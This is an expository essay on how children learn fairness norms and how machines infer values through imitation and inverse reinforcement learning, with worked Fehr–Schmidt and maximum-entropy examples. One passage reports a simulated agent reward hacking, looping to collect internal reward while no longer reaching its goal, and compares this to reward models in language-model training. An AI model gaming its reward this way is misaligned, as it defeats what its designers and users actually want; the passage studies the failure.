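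Punishment makes children share more equally, at least while the punisher is there. In *Third-party punishment promotes fairness in children*, Martin, Martin and McAuliffe (2021) had 121 children aged six to nine choose between a fairer and a less fair division with a partner. A third party punished some children whenever they chose the less fair division, only watched others, and was absent for the rest. Children who faced punishment chose more fairly than those in either of the other groups, and the effect was strongest among the younger children.

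Comparing the punished children with those who were only watched helps to separate the effect of punishment from concern for reputation. If children had shared only to look good, being watched should have had as much effect as being punished. The penalty seems to have added something, either because children learned from it that a choice was wrong or because it made that choice less profitable. Younger children may have responded more because an older child who already knows the rule would learn less from the penalty.

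Punishment can also increase cooperation before anyone uses it. *The roots of cooperation* (Bašić, Bindra and colleagues, 2024) compared third-party punishment with two kinds of reciprocity among 929 children aged three to six, who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In such games, young children cooperate more when a third party can punish them, even in rounds before the first penalty. They cannot yet have learned from being punished, so they must be anticipating it.

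### What onlookers learn

*From imitation to implementation* tested whether children can learn a rule by seeing someone else corrected, which would be faster than having to break every rule themselves. Some of the 120 two- and three-year-olds saw an adult object to something they or another person had done. Others saw only the proper way to do it. Children who had seen the adult object protested more when someone later did the forbidden thing, and it made no difference whose mistake the adult had corrected.

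Two-year-olds protested only against the exact action the adult had objected to. Three-year-olds also protested against a new action that did not fit the norm, so they seem to have understood that there was a right way to do it and that other ways were wrong. They protested fairly often even when they had not seen any correction, which two-year-olds rarely did. A two-year-old may begin by imitating the objection and only later grasp the rule behind it.

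That experiment measured whether children protested, not whether they shared. The closest evidence on the effect of seeing someone punished for an unfair split is not from research on children. *The source of punishment matters* (Chen, Zeng and Ma, 2020) compared people who saw a third party punish an unfair divider with people who saw the victim do it. In two experiments, those who saw the third party punish were more convinced that unfair splits were unusual and unacceptable, and they behaved less selfishly. In Bicchieri's terms, the punishment changed both their empirical and their normative expectations. Punishment by a stranger suggests a rule that others share, because it is less likely than a victim's to come from personal anger alone.

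Onlookers can also learn from seeing someone choose not to punish. In Vancouver, some children saw the model call a 4–0 split unfair and then do nothing about it. Among children who had not seen the model's decision, the odds of punishing such a split rose about 2.6-fold with each year of age, but among those who had seen the model do nothing, the odds fell by about 40% a year. Older children apparently took the model's restraint as guidance. This was reasonable, because the model had noticed the unfairness and could easily have responded. Outside a laboratory, a bystander's inaction is rarely so easy to interpret, and machines that learn from sanctions face the same difficulty.

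### Fear of being caught

One might object that punishment only teaches children to avoid getting caught. Fear of a penalty would be enough to explain why children shared more fairly in Martin's experiment and why young children cooperate before anyone has punished them.

Even a child who is only afraid of punishment has to learn what leads to it. To avoid losing his sweets again, Ben has to work out that the teacher took them because he kept all six, not because he was eating in class. So fear can lead him to learn the rule. Fear can also be part of following a norm, as it is for some people in Bicchieri's account. The objection is stronger against the claim that punishment makes children accept a rule as right.

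Fear also doesn't explain why children punish others. A child who had learned only that selfish people lose their sweets would have no reason to give up a sweet to make a selfish stranger lose some, or to protest when somebody else broke a rule. Yet three-year-olds do protest when others break a rule, even when the action is new to them.

This reply assumes that children punish because they object to unfairness, but they might do it to impress the adult running the experiment. *Children’s Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* argues against such strategic explanations because young children often punish when they have nothing to gain and no reputation to protect. Twardawski and Hilbig (2020), in *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, separate three further motives: evening out the harm, stopping the culprit from doing it again,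 and discouraging imitators. None of these involves fear, but a child who acts on one of them isn't necessarily upholding a norm.

A better test of what punishment teaches would let punished children divide sweets again with nobody watching. Children who had learned only to fear the punisher should go back to keeping the larger share, while those who now followed the norm should keep sharing as long as they still believed that other children shared and thought they should too. Telling some of the children who kept sharing that their classmates no longer cared about it would show whether their sharing depended on that belief or had become a preference of their own.

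## Copying responses or inferring preferences: experiments on how fairness is learned

Suppose Ben accepts a split that gives him four sweets and another child one, and Anna tells him that she would have refused in his place. Ben could learn only to refuse 4–1 splits. Or he could infer how much Anna minds having more than another child, and use that to work out what she would want in other cases.

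The difference shows only when Ben meets a new split. He can use Anna's remark to predict her response to 5–1 only if he has inferred a preference from it, rather than just stored a response. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, somebody who refuses 4–1 has a β above 4/3, and anyone with a β above 5/4 refuses 5–1, so Anna should refuse 5–1 too. Refusing 3–1 takes a β above 3/2, so Ben cannot yet tell what she would do there. Inferring a preference from choices like this is IRL on a very small scale.

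### Deciding on behalf of a Teacher

Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, used the ultimatum game to test whether adults copy responses or infer the preferences behind them. Their first experiment had 200 American participants with an average age of 37. Each began as a responder, accepting or rejecting proposed splits of a dollar. The offers were roughly 10–90, 30–70, 50–50, 70–30 and 90–10, with the responder's share first.

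Participants then made the same decisions for another responder, called the Teacher, with none of their own money at stake. After each of 100 decisions, they saw whether the Teacher would have accepted or rejected the offer. On three trials in five, they also saw how fair the Teacher thought the offer was. Finally, they played for themselves again.

The experimenters set the Teacher's answers in advance. Half the participants had an envious Teacher, who wanted to reject 90% of 10–90 offers and 75% of 30–70 offers, and accept all others. The other half had an egalitarian Teacher, who also wanted to reject 75% of 70–30 offers and 90% of 90–10 offers. The table shows the percentage of offers participants rejected for themselves before the teaching, and the change afterwards in percentage points.

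| Offer (own share first) | Envious Teacher: before | Change | Egalitarian Teacher: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–90 | 54% | +18 | 67% | +14 |
| 30–70 | 25% | +14 | 34% | +12 |
| 50–50 | 3% | +2 | 3% | +3 |
| 70–30 | 6% | −1 | 5% | +9 |
| 90–10 | 9% | −3 | 8% | +12 |

Both groups became more likely to reject low offers, which both Teachers disliked. Only the people with the egalitarian Teacher became more likely to reject offers that favoured themselves. The change in rejections differed between the groups by 10 points for 70–30 offers (p = 0.013) and by 15 points for 90–10 offers (p < 0.001). The fairness rating of 90–10 offers, on a seven-point scale, also fell by about 0.8 among people with the egalitarian Teacher and rose by about 0.3 among those with the envious one.

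Even after all that feedback, the egalitarian Teacher's pupils rejected only about a fifth of 90–10 offers, although the Teacher would have rejected nine in ten. From the start, they had rated such offers as slightly unfair but nearly always accepted them. This resembles the behavior of the younger children who knew the rule but kept the stickers.

### Two ways to learn from the same correction

To see how participants had learned, Zhang and colleagues fitted seven models to the decisions people made on the Teacher's behalf. Three of them are simple forms of reinforcement learning. They keep a separate value Q for accepting and for rejecting each kind of offer, and after each decision they update the value of the action taken:

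Q ← Q + η · (R − Q)

R is 1 if the Teacher would have done the same and 0 if not, and the learning rate η sets how far one piece of feedback moves the value. Say η is 0.1 and the value of rejecting a 70–30 offer is 0.5. If the participant rejects the offer and the Teacher agrees, the value rises to 0.55. The values for 90–10 offers do not change.

The preference-inference model keeps only two estimates, the Teacher's α and β, and assumes that the Teacher rejects any offer worth less than nothing. It measures the gap from an even 50 rather than from the other player's share, so its α and β are twice as large as in the usual formula. An offer of 70–30 is then worth 70 − 20β and one of 90–10 is worth 90 − 40β. A Teacher who rejects 70–30 must have a β above 70/20 = 3.5. If the learner's estimate is already higher than that, it stays as it is. Otherwise it moves towards the bound:

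β ← β + η · (3.5 − β)

Acceptances instead lower an estimate that is too high, and α changes in the same way after low offers. The learner rejects an offer worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(τU)), where a larger τ means less random choice.

A learner with an η of 0.1 might start with an estimate of 1.5. Each time the Teacher rejects a 70–30 offer, the estimate rises, first to 1.7, then to 1.88, and to about 2.3 by the fifth rejection. Rejecting a 90–10 offer requires a β above only 90/40 = 2.25, so the learner would now probably reject one on the Teacher's behalf, without having had any feedback on 90–10 offers.

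Preference inference described participants' decisions best, after a penalty for each model's number of parameters. In an early round of the comparison, a model in which people never learned and applied a fixed α and β throughout came second, scoring 9,494 against 9,130 for preference inference (lower is better). The best action-value model scored 10,995. Much of preference inference's lead over the action-value models thus comes from using α and β to represent a dislike of unequal splits, and participants already had some of that dislike before the experiment. The smaller gap between 9,494 and 9,130 better measures what inference from feedback adds.

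The winning model also makes a mistake that a good learner would avoid. With a learning rate below 1, the estimate in the example can approach 3.5 but never pass it. At 3.5, the learner rejects 70–30 half the time, while the Teacher rejects it three times in four. One reviewer pointed out that somebody who began by rejecting 30–70 more than half the time would drift away from the Teacher, because occasional acceptances would lower α and rejections would not raise it back above that bound. Zhang and colleagues tried a version with a higher bound, which fitted better but still did not fully match how people treated that offer, and they kept the simpler model.

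### Offers that the Teacher never commented on

The second experiment directly tested the prediction about new offers. Another 200 adults followed the same procedure, but got no feedback on 10–90 or 90–10 offers and more feedback on 30–70 and 70–30 offers. If people store a separate response for each offer, the Teacher should not affect how they treat the extreme offers.

When deciding for the Teacher, participants did carry over what they had learned. Those with the egalitarian Teacher rejected 90–10 offers increasingly often over the trials, and this increase was clearly larger than among those with the envious Teacher (p = 0.002).

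The evidence is weaker for the decisions participants later made for themselves. Rejections of 10–90 rose by 13 points after the egalitarian Teacher and 18 after the envious one (p < 0.001 for both). Rejections of 90–10 rose by only 6 points after the egalitarian Teacher, which fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.060). The two groups did differ reliably on this offer, by 12 points (p = 0.004), but half of that difference came from people with the envious Teacher, who rejected it less often than before. People with the egalitarian Teacher did not become reliably more likely to reject 70–30 for themselves (3 points, p = 0.35), even though it was the offer they had practised on.

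These adults therefore seem to have inferred what the Teacher wanted in cases they had never seen, but to have adopted little of it when their own money was involved. Learning someone's values is a separate step from adopting them, so a model that describes the learning well may explain little about the adoption.

A reviewer objected that without a group that had no Teacher, nobody can tell which Teacher caused the difference. The envious Teacher accepted every generous offer and called it fair, which may have taught that Teacher's pupils to stop feeling bad about such offers. Zhang and colleagues accept that this is possible. This explanation fits the second experiment better than the first, where the egalitarian Teacher's pupils changed by 12 points and the others hardly changed. The rise in rejections of low offers is also hard to attribute to the Teachers, because both disliked those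 offers and people might have grown more resentful as the game went on. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, however, a Teacher who answered at random produced little change, which is evidence against growing resentment. The editors of eLife, which published the experiments, rated the evidence for the main claims "incomplete".

Applying a lesson to a new case does not require a theory of anyone's mind, either. The same reviewer cited Little Albert, an infant whom psychologists taught to fear a rat and who then feared rabbits too, presumably because they look somewhat like rats. Zhang and colleagues responded by adding a seventh model, in which feedback on one offer also changes the values of similar offers. It reproduced the learning curves reasonably well once they built in an initial dislike of unequal splits, but it used more parameters than the preference-inference model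 and fitted less well. This comparison does not rule out every alternative, because a participant could have learned a rule about offers, such as "reject anything far from half", without thinking about the Teacher's feelings.

That last possibility matters for the study of norms because a rule applies to everybody, while a preference belongs to one person. The experiments included only one Teacher, so they cannot distinguish between the two.

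### What a version with children would need

The participants were adults who had formed their views on fairness long ago. They also had far more help than a child who only watches. They guessed, were corrected, and often saw a fairness rating as well, so they learned from reactions and commentary as much as from behavior. Zhang and colleagues largely dropped the term "vicarious learning" after a reviewer objected to using it for such a procedure. They measured the effect straight after the lessons, so it may not have lasted until the next day.

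Researchers could use the inequity game to answer the same question with children aged four to twelve. A Teacher could comment only on 2–1 splits, and the researchers could then test the children on 4–1. In the usual formula, refusing 2–1 takes a β above 2, which is more than refusing 4–1 requires. A child who inferred the Teacher's preference would therefore expect a refusal in both cases, while a child who had stored a response would not know what to expect for 4–1. Some children would need to play without a Teacher, or with one who answered at random, to show how much refusals change on their own. Others should only watch the Teacher play, with no chance to guess and be corrected. Few four-year-olds would sit through a hundred trials, so the comparison would have to rely more on a few informative splits than on fitted learning curves.

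Each child should decide both for the Teacher and for themselves, preferably in private. Younger children might predict the Teacher's refusals correctly and still pull the green handle when the four sweets were their own. That would suggest that children's willingness to give something up develops by about eight, more than their ability to infer. To find out whether a child had learned one person's taste or a rule, the researchers could ask what a second, unfamiliar adult would want, or have a puppet accept 4–1 and see whether the child protests. Dakar and Andhra Pradesh would be good places to run the experiment, because children there did not reliably refuse an advantage to begin with. The researchers should also test the children again a week later.

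### Inferring what a whole group cares about

An older paper, *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017), applies the idea of inferring preferences to moral learning in general. Children see too few cases to learn moral choices one by one. For example, a child has to decide how to treat people whom nobody in the family has ever met. The paper proposes that the child infers how much weight other people give to a few general principles.

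In their model, a person's utility is a weighted sum of everyone's welfare:

U = (1 − g) · own welfare + g · Σ cⱼ · welfare of person j

Here g is how much the person cares about others in general, and cⱼ is how much they care about person j. The value of cⱼ is the sum of the weights on the principles that apply to j, such as being family, belonging to the same group, having returned favours, or just being a person. A further term covers personal feelings, such as love for a particular friend.

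Suppose a woman for whom g is one half gives up 3 sweets so that her cousin Tom can have 5, but does not do the same for a stranger. Giving is worth it to her only if 5c is greater than 3, so c is above 0.6 for Tom and below 0.6 for the stranger. A child who saw enough choices like these could conclude that she gives extra weight to family, and could then roughly predict how she would treat a cousin who has not been born yet. A child who had learned only that she gives sweets to Tom would have to learn separately how she treats the new cousin.

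People do not always act on their values, so the child cannot treat any single choice as proof. The model uses Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a set of weights, given the choices observed, is proportional to how likely those choices would be under those weights, multiplied by how plausible the weights were beforehand. It also assumes that people in one group have similar weights, scattered around a group average, so the learner can infer something about all the members from watching a few. In a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, learners who mostly saw their relatives and their own group quickly worked out those people's values but remained unsure about the other group's.

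The learner's own values come from a separate process. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that learners move their weights towards those of the people they care about, especially those they care about most. In the simulations, a learner with a very strong attachment to a caregiver ended up with that caregiver's values, while one with a weaker attachment ended up close to the group average. Agta children's generosity tracked that of the adults in their camp and not that of their own parents, so on this account they would be less attached learners, at least for sharing.

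Learners also adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. Huckleberry Finn grows fond of Jim, a man escaping slavery, which conflicts with his belief that only white people count. Changing the belief resolves the conflict and also benefits other black people. In the simulations, a society in which everyone favoured their own kind came to value outsiders only through this kind of adjustment, unless a moral exemplar appeared.

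The theory explains how a child could get from a few examples to a general outlook, but the only evidence for it is from simulations, and many other learning rules might work equally well. It also cannot explain why children refuse offers in the inequity game. Refusing 4–1 takes sweets from both children, so nobody who gives positive weight to both children's welfare would do it. Nor would they refuse 1–4, unless the child dislikes the partner enough to want them to have less. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that their principles leave out proportionality, which sharing by merit requires. To learn fairness as children practise it, a learner would also need to infer something like α and β.

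This matters for their proposal to build a broad set of principles into a machine and let it learn the weights from people. They warn that a machine with too little built in would learn slowly and generalise badly, and that one with too restrictive a set could not represent the values people have. A machine with only the principles in their model could not represent the values of people who give something up to keep shares equal.

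### Keeping a value after the caregiver has gone

Values also have to survive without supervision. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, point out that this is a puzzle for any agent that learns from reward. If Ben shares because his mother smiles when he does, he should stop once she is no longer there to smile. Their answer is that the learner builds an internal stand-in for the caregiver's approval:

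U = Rₑ + P · Rₛ + (1 − P) · Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward or penalty from the world, such as losing a sweet. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. Rₛ is the caregiver's approval, and Rᵢ is the agent's prediction of what that approval would have been. While the caregiver is present, a neural network learns to predict the approval from the situation and the action. After the caregiver leaves, the agent keeps learning from these predictions.

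They tested this with a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid. Each step forward carried a small penalty, and a caregiver rewarded the agent for reaching a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square, since moving now brought only penalties, while an agent with the internal reward carried on as before. After training on grids with one obstacle, the agent with the internal reward also kept improving on grids with five without the caregiver, and did about as well as an agent that the caregiver still rewarded.

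In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent for clearing a boulder out of a second agent's way. The agent with the internal reward kept helping after the caregiver left.

But the stand-in has to be accurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to move in loops that earned more and more internal reward while it reached the green square less often. This is called reward hacking, which happens when an agent scores well on a reward that no longer matches what its designer wanted. The researchers note that human feedback on language models works in a similar way. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model is then trained on those predictions.

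A caregiver's approval can also be ambiguous. If the caregiver had said "well done" when the agent lifted the boulder, as a parent naturally would, the agent might have concluded that the goal was to lift boulders.

The formula offers one explanation of why adults adopted so little of the egalitarian Teacher's view. Rejecting a 90–10 offer on the Teacher's behalf cost them nothing, so a faint sense that the Teacher would approve was enough. When they decided for themselves, that sense had to outweigh the loss of 90 cents. The formula would also fit the children who know the rule at four and follow it at eight, if their internal reward for sharing grows stronger over those years. Nobody has tested this on children, and the simulated agent had to give up very little.

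Such a reward could lead Ben to share even when nobody is watching. But it would make his sharing depend on what other children do, as a social norm requires, only if his mother's approval had also depended on that and he had been able to notice.

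## How imitation and inverse reinforcement learning work, and what behaviour leaves undetermined

The adults who learned a Teacher's view of fairness saw one isolated choice at a time. Machines often have to learn from people making a series of choices, where each choice affects the options for the next, as when a driver chooses which way to turn. Researchers model such sequences of choices as Markov decision processes (MDPs).

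### States, actions and rewards

As Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, define it, an MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. It also has a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the discounted total:

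r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Suppose Anna gives Ben a sweet today, and Ben always repays a sweet with two the next day. If her reward is the number of sweets she gains or loses and γ is 0.9, giving is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, so she gives even though she does not care about Ben. An observer who did not know that Ben repays favours would have to explain the gift by some concern for him. An IRL algorithm therefore usually starts with the whole MDP except the reward function.

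"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. If the reward also depends only on these, the agent can choose well by looking only at the current state.

The inequity game is a very simple MDP. The state is the split on the trays, and the actions are pulling the green or the red handle. The child's choice doesn't affect the next split, so the child gains nothing by planning ahead.

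### Copying actions

Imitation learning turns a demonstration into a list of pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the demonstrator took there. The learner then fits a policy that predicts the action from the state, much as it might learn to label photographs. This is supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer, and it requires no theory of what the demonstrator wants.

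The method works well where new situations resemble the demonstrated ones. But a mistake can lead the learner to a state that the demonstrator never entered. A driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane, for example, never shows how to steer back from the verge. With no examples to follow, the learner is likely to make another mistake, and errors build up. Even a learner that errs on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps.

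In the inequity game, mistakes do not build up, but an imitator can still get new splits wrong. If it has seen a child refuse 1–4 and accept 1–1, it might also refuse 2–3, since the partner gets more. But if the child's α is 0.5, 2–3 is worth 1.5 to the child, who would accept it.

### Maximum-entropy IRL step by step

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that allows for imperfect demonstrators. They assume that the reward for a path, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, is a weighted sum of its features. For a taxi ride, these might be the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. The probability that a person takes a given path is then:

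P(path) = e^(w·f) / Z

Here f lists the path's feature totals, and w lists the weight on each feature. Z is the sum of e^(w·f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

Many other formulas would also reproduce the average feature totals in the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues chose this one because it has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads probability over the paths as evenly as possible while still matching those totals. It therefore assumes no preferences beyond those needed to match them.

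The algorithm finds the weights in a loop:

1. Guess the weights.
2. Compute the policy that those weights imply, and how often it would visit each state.
3. Compare the resulting feature totals with those in the demonstrations.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that the demonstrations contain more of, and lower the weight of any that they contain less of.
5. Repeat until the totals match.

The size of each adjustment comes from the gradient, the direction in which the demonstrations become more probable fastest:

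gradient = average features in the demonstrations − Σ P(path) · f(path)

The sum is the average that the current weights predict. Computing it by listing every path would take far too long, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. The algorithm instead works backwards from the end to find how likely each action is in each state, then forwards to find the expected number of visits to each state.

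Each split in the inequity game offers only two paths, accepting and refusing. Refusing has no features, so its reward is 0, and the formula becomes P(accept) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·f)). Suppose a child accepts 27 of 100 splits of 1–4 and 88 of 100 splits of 1–1, and the two features are the child's own sweets and how many sweets the child is behind. Across the accepted splits, the first feature adds up to 27 + 88 = 115 and the second to 27 × 3 = 81.

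With both weights at zero, the model accepts half of all splits, so it collects 100 sweets and falls behind by a total of 150. The child's totals differ from these by +15 and −69. Moving each weight by a two-hundredth of its difference makes the weights 0.075 and −0.345. The model now accepts about 28 of the 1–4 splits and 52 of the 1–1 splits, for totals of 80 and 83. It falls behind about as much as the child does but collects too few sweets, so the next adjustment mainly raises the weight on sweets. The weights eventually settle at about 2 and −1. Dividing the size of the second weight by the first gives the child's α, 0.5.

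Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records from 25 drivers over 12 weeks. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. The predictions matched 79% of the distance driven on average, compared with 72% for a model in which drivers took the fastest route. The method beat other IRL methods by between one and four percentage points. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, is suited to environments where chance affects what happens. It was the most popular form of IRL by 2022, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

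### Two children who refuse equally often

It helps to write the same formula with the Fehr–Schmidt utility U and a separate number θ, which measures how consistently the child chooses, as τ did for the Teacher's pupils:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θU))

The child in the last example has an α of 0.5 and a θ of 2. For this child, a 1–4 split is worth −0.5, so θU is −1 and the child refuses 73% of the time.

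Suppose a second child is twice as envious but much less consistent, with an α of 1 and a θ of 0.5. The split is worth −2 to this child, so θU is again −1 and the refusal rate is again 73%. Watching more 1–4 splits would not help an observer tell the two children apart.

Equal splits distinguish the two children, because envy doesn't affect how either child values 1–1. The first child refuses 12% of equal splits and the second refuses 38%. Researchers could therefore also use the equal trials in the Boston game to measure θ.

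This works only if θ is the same on all trials. A child with an α of 1 might be consistent on easy equal splits (θ = 2) and erratic on harder 1–4 splits (θ = 0.5). That child would refuse 73% of 1–4 splits and 12% of equal ones, the same as the first child. This is plausible, because children in Boston took longer to decide on 1–4 splits than on 1–1 splits. Decision times can help here, as they did in the seven-country study.

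### Envy or spite

Even a learner that knew θ could mistake one motive for another. For example, one child might have an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.2, while another is spiteful and values a split at the number of sweets received minus half the number the partner receives. Both children value refusing a split at 0.

| Outcome | Value to the child averse to inequity | Value to the spiteful child |
|---|---|---|
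| 1–4 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 1–1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4–1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 1–0 | 0.8 | 1 |

If each child always takes the option they prefer, both refuse 1–4 and accept 1–1 and 4–1, so their choices in the standard inequity game are identical. If an experimenter instead lets them choose between 1–1 and 1–0, the first child gives the partner a sweet and the spiteful child leaves the partner with nothing. Spite is a plausible motive, since some five- and six-year-olds do take fewer sweets in order to have more than their partner.

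If the children sometimes choose the worse option, their refusal rates give another clue, but an unreliable one. A spiteful child with a θ of 1 refuses 73% of 1–4 splits and 38% of 1–1 splits, as does the child with an α of 1 and a θ of 0.5.

The limits a researcher sets on the formula's parameters can also hide spite. Doubling the spiteful child's values gives exactly the Fehr–Schmidt formula with an α of 1 and a β of −1, but Fehr and Schmidt excluded negative values of β. A machine that kept to their limits could observe the spiteful child choose 1–0 a thousand times and still estimate β no lower than zero, the value at which a child does not care which of the two options it gets.

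### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell drew attention to this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and called it degeneracy. Any policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. One of them assigns zero reward to everything, which makes all policies equally good.

They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour most clearly beats the alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they also preferred small rewards that are zero in most states. This preference for simplicity is reasonable but can mislead. For the child with a β of 0.2, it would favour a β of zero, because zero is enough to explain all the child's choices in the standard game.

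A machine that only has to match the demonstrator may not need the right reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's reward function, even though it may never recover that function. The algorithm requires the expert's reward to be a weighted sum of known features. If the machine collects the same average amount of every feature as the expert, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are.

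This reassurance holds only while the circumstances stay the same. If a machine watched the spiteful child play the standard game and concluded that the child disliked inequality, it could still play that game well on the child's behalf. But it would pick the wrong option the first time it had to choose between 1–1 and 1–0.

### People who do not act on what they want

All these methods assume that people tend to choose what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without that assumption. They split the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns what the person wants into actions and includes any biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward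 function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the person wants.

A child who refuses a 1–4 split may dislike being behind and choose sensibly. The child may instead love being behind but always choose the opposite of what would be satisfying, or may want nothing and pull the red handle out of habit. Watching the child respond to other splits does not rule out the second explanation, which predicts the same choice as the first for every split.

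Preferring the simplest explanation does not favour the sensible child. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could state it. Reversing the sign of the reward and of the planner turns a sensible child into a contrary one and adds very little to the program. The child of habit is simpler still, because that explanation need only list what the child does. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies, which should make it longer. This last claim is argued rather than proved, because nobody can yet write out a realistic explanation in full.

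Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they make mistakes, and that it cannot get these from observations alone. People often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, so they presumably share such assumptions.

Children's sharing is a more ordinary example than the contrary child. The six-year-olds who kept most of their stickers may have valued sharing but lacked self-control, or they may have valued the stickers more. Their behaviour fits both explanations. They correctly predicted that they would favour themselves, but this counts against the first explanation only if we assume they answered honestly.

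IRL can still be useful despite the theorem. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that people are more likely to take a path the more they value it, which rules out the contrary child. But the method may treat some other regular influence on behaviour as a preference. In the Boston pilot sessions, some children refused sweets because they disliked the colour. If unpopular colours had happened to appear mostly in 1–4 splits, the algorithm would have attributed those refusals to envy.

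### Varied situations, prior knowledge and questions

Observing people in more varied situations removes much of the ambiguity if the learner correctly models how they choose. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that a learner can identify the reward of an agent whose choices are partly random if it sees the agent act on the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors.

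The requirement of "the same reward" is hard to meet for a social norm. If Anna shares only to follow a norm, her β will seem to change when she moves to a school where nobody shares. A learner that combined observations from both schools would estimate an average β that described her in neither. To avoid this, it would have to include other children's behaviour among the features, and so would need some indication that their behaviour matters.

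Prior knowledge can also help. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines it with the observed actions to give each possible reward function a probability. Suppose a learner initially thinks a child is nine times as likely to be averse to inequity as to be spiteful, and that either kind of child chooses the option they prefer nine times out of ten. After any number of 1–4, 1–1 and 4–1 splits, the odds are still nine to one because the two explanations predict the same responses, so the learner's conclusion depends entirely on its initial beliefs. If the child then chooses 1–0 over 1–1, the two explanations become equally likely, and a second such choice makes spite nine times as likely as inequity aversion.

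An informative choice may take a long time to come up, so a learner could ask for one. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, suggest as future work that a machine could set its demonstrator new tasks chosen to resolve its uncertainty. A learner unsure whether its demonstrator is spiteful would offer a choice between 1–1 and 1–0 straight away. But people may choose differently when they know they are being tested or watched. American children, for example, refused 4–1 much less often in private than in front of the partner.

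### Inferring rules instead of rewards

Kasenberg and Scheutz belong to a group at Tufts University that doubts whether a reward function is a good way to represent a norm. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that judging an action involves intentions, reasons, norms and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A reward function contains none of these explicitly, so it gives people little to discuss or correct. A learner may also never see what to do in a forbidden situation, because people who obey the norm avoid such situations.

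Their most precise objection concerns norms that depend on the past. Suppose Anna and Ben play a game every morning and take turns to go first. If the state contains only what is on the table, it is the same every morning. Any reward function that depends only on this state has an optimal policy that always picks the same child, which breaks the rule every other day. Choosing by coin toss would also break it half the time on average. Arnold and colleagues make the same argument with an MDP of three states, in which two norms together require an agent to alternate between two actions in one of the states.

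Kasenberg and colleagues tested the objection with a simulated care robot that was supposed to help a patient from when the patient consented until they withdrew consent. At each step, the patient signalled consent or withdrawal with a probability of 10%, and the state did not record the last signal. A standard IRL algorithm was trained on 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each. In each of 500 repetitions, the learned policy was wrong in 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding it when the patient wanted it.

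Adding the patient's last signal to the state would solve the problem, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers who know which part of the past matters already know most of the norm. Recording the entire past does not work either, because then no state ever occurs twice and the learner cannot generalise. They accept that a learner could discover what to remember while it learns the reward, perhaps with a neural network that has a memory. Their objection therefore applies more to standard IRL than to reward learning in general.

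Their alternative is to infer the rule itself, written in linear temporal logic. This is ordinary logic with extra symbols for time, such as G for "always", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". The rule about taking turns becomes:

G((Anna first → X Ben first) ∧ (Ben first → X Anna first))

Kasenberg and Scheutz search for short rules that the demonstrator follows much better than someone acting at random would. They measure a violation by counting the time steps one would have to delete for the rest to obey the rule, giving later steps less weight. The search keeps a population of 100 candidate rules and recombines them over 50 generations.

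In one test, a demonstrator kept trying to reach a good state, but each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. When the program scored rules by what actually happened, the correct rule, "always be in the good state", was among the best in only 2 of 20 runs. In the other 18, it found no rule better than a contradictory one that no behaviour could satisfy. When it scored rules by what the demonstrator was trying to do, it found the correct rule every time. Similarly, if a child tries to share sweets but drops them, an observer who looks only at the outcome can miss that the child was trying to share.

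The second test involved a cleaning robot that had to vacuum until the room was clean, stopping to recharge its battery. The program never recovered the rule the robot was following. It found shorter rules that would lead to the same behaviour, such as "the room should always be clean". Rules in temporal logic are easier for a person to read than rewards, but they are ambiguous in the same way, because several rules can fit what the demonstrator did. The search also took about nine hours when it included intentions, for a world with only 77 states and five actions.

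Kasenberg and colleagues did not show that their method could learn the consent rule either, though they write that it could in principle, given a long time. The method also needs a list of the facts a rule may mention. If "the other children share" is not on the list, the method cannot learn that Anna's sharing depends on it.

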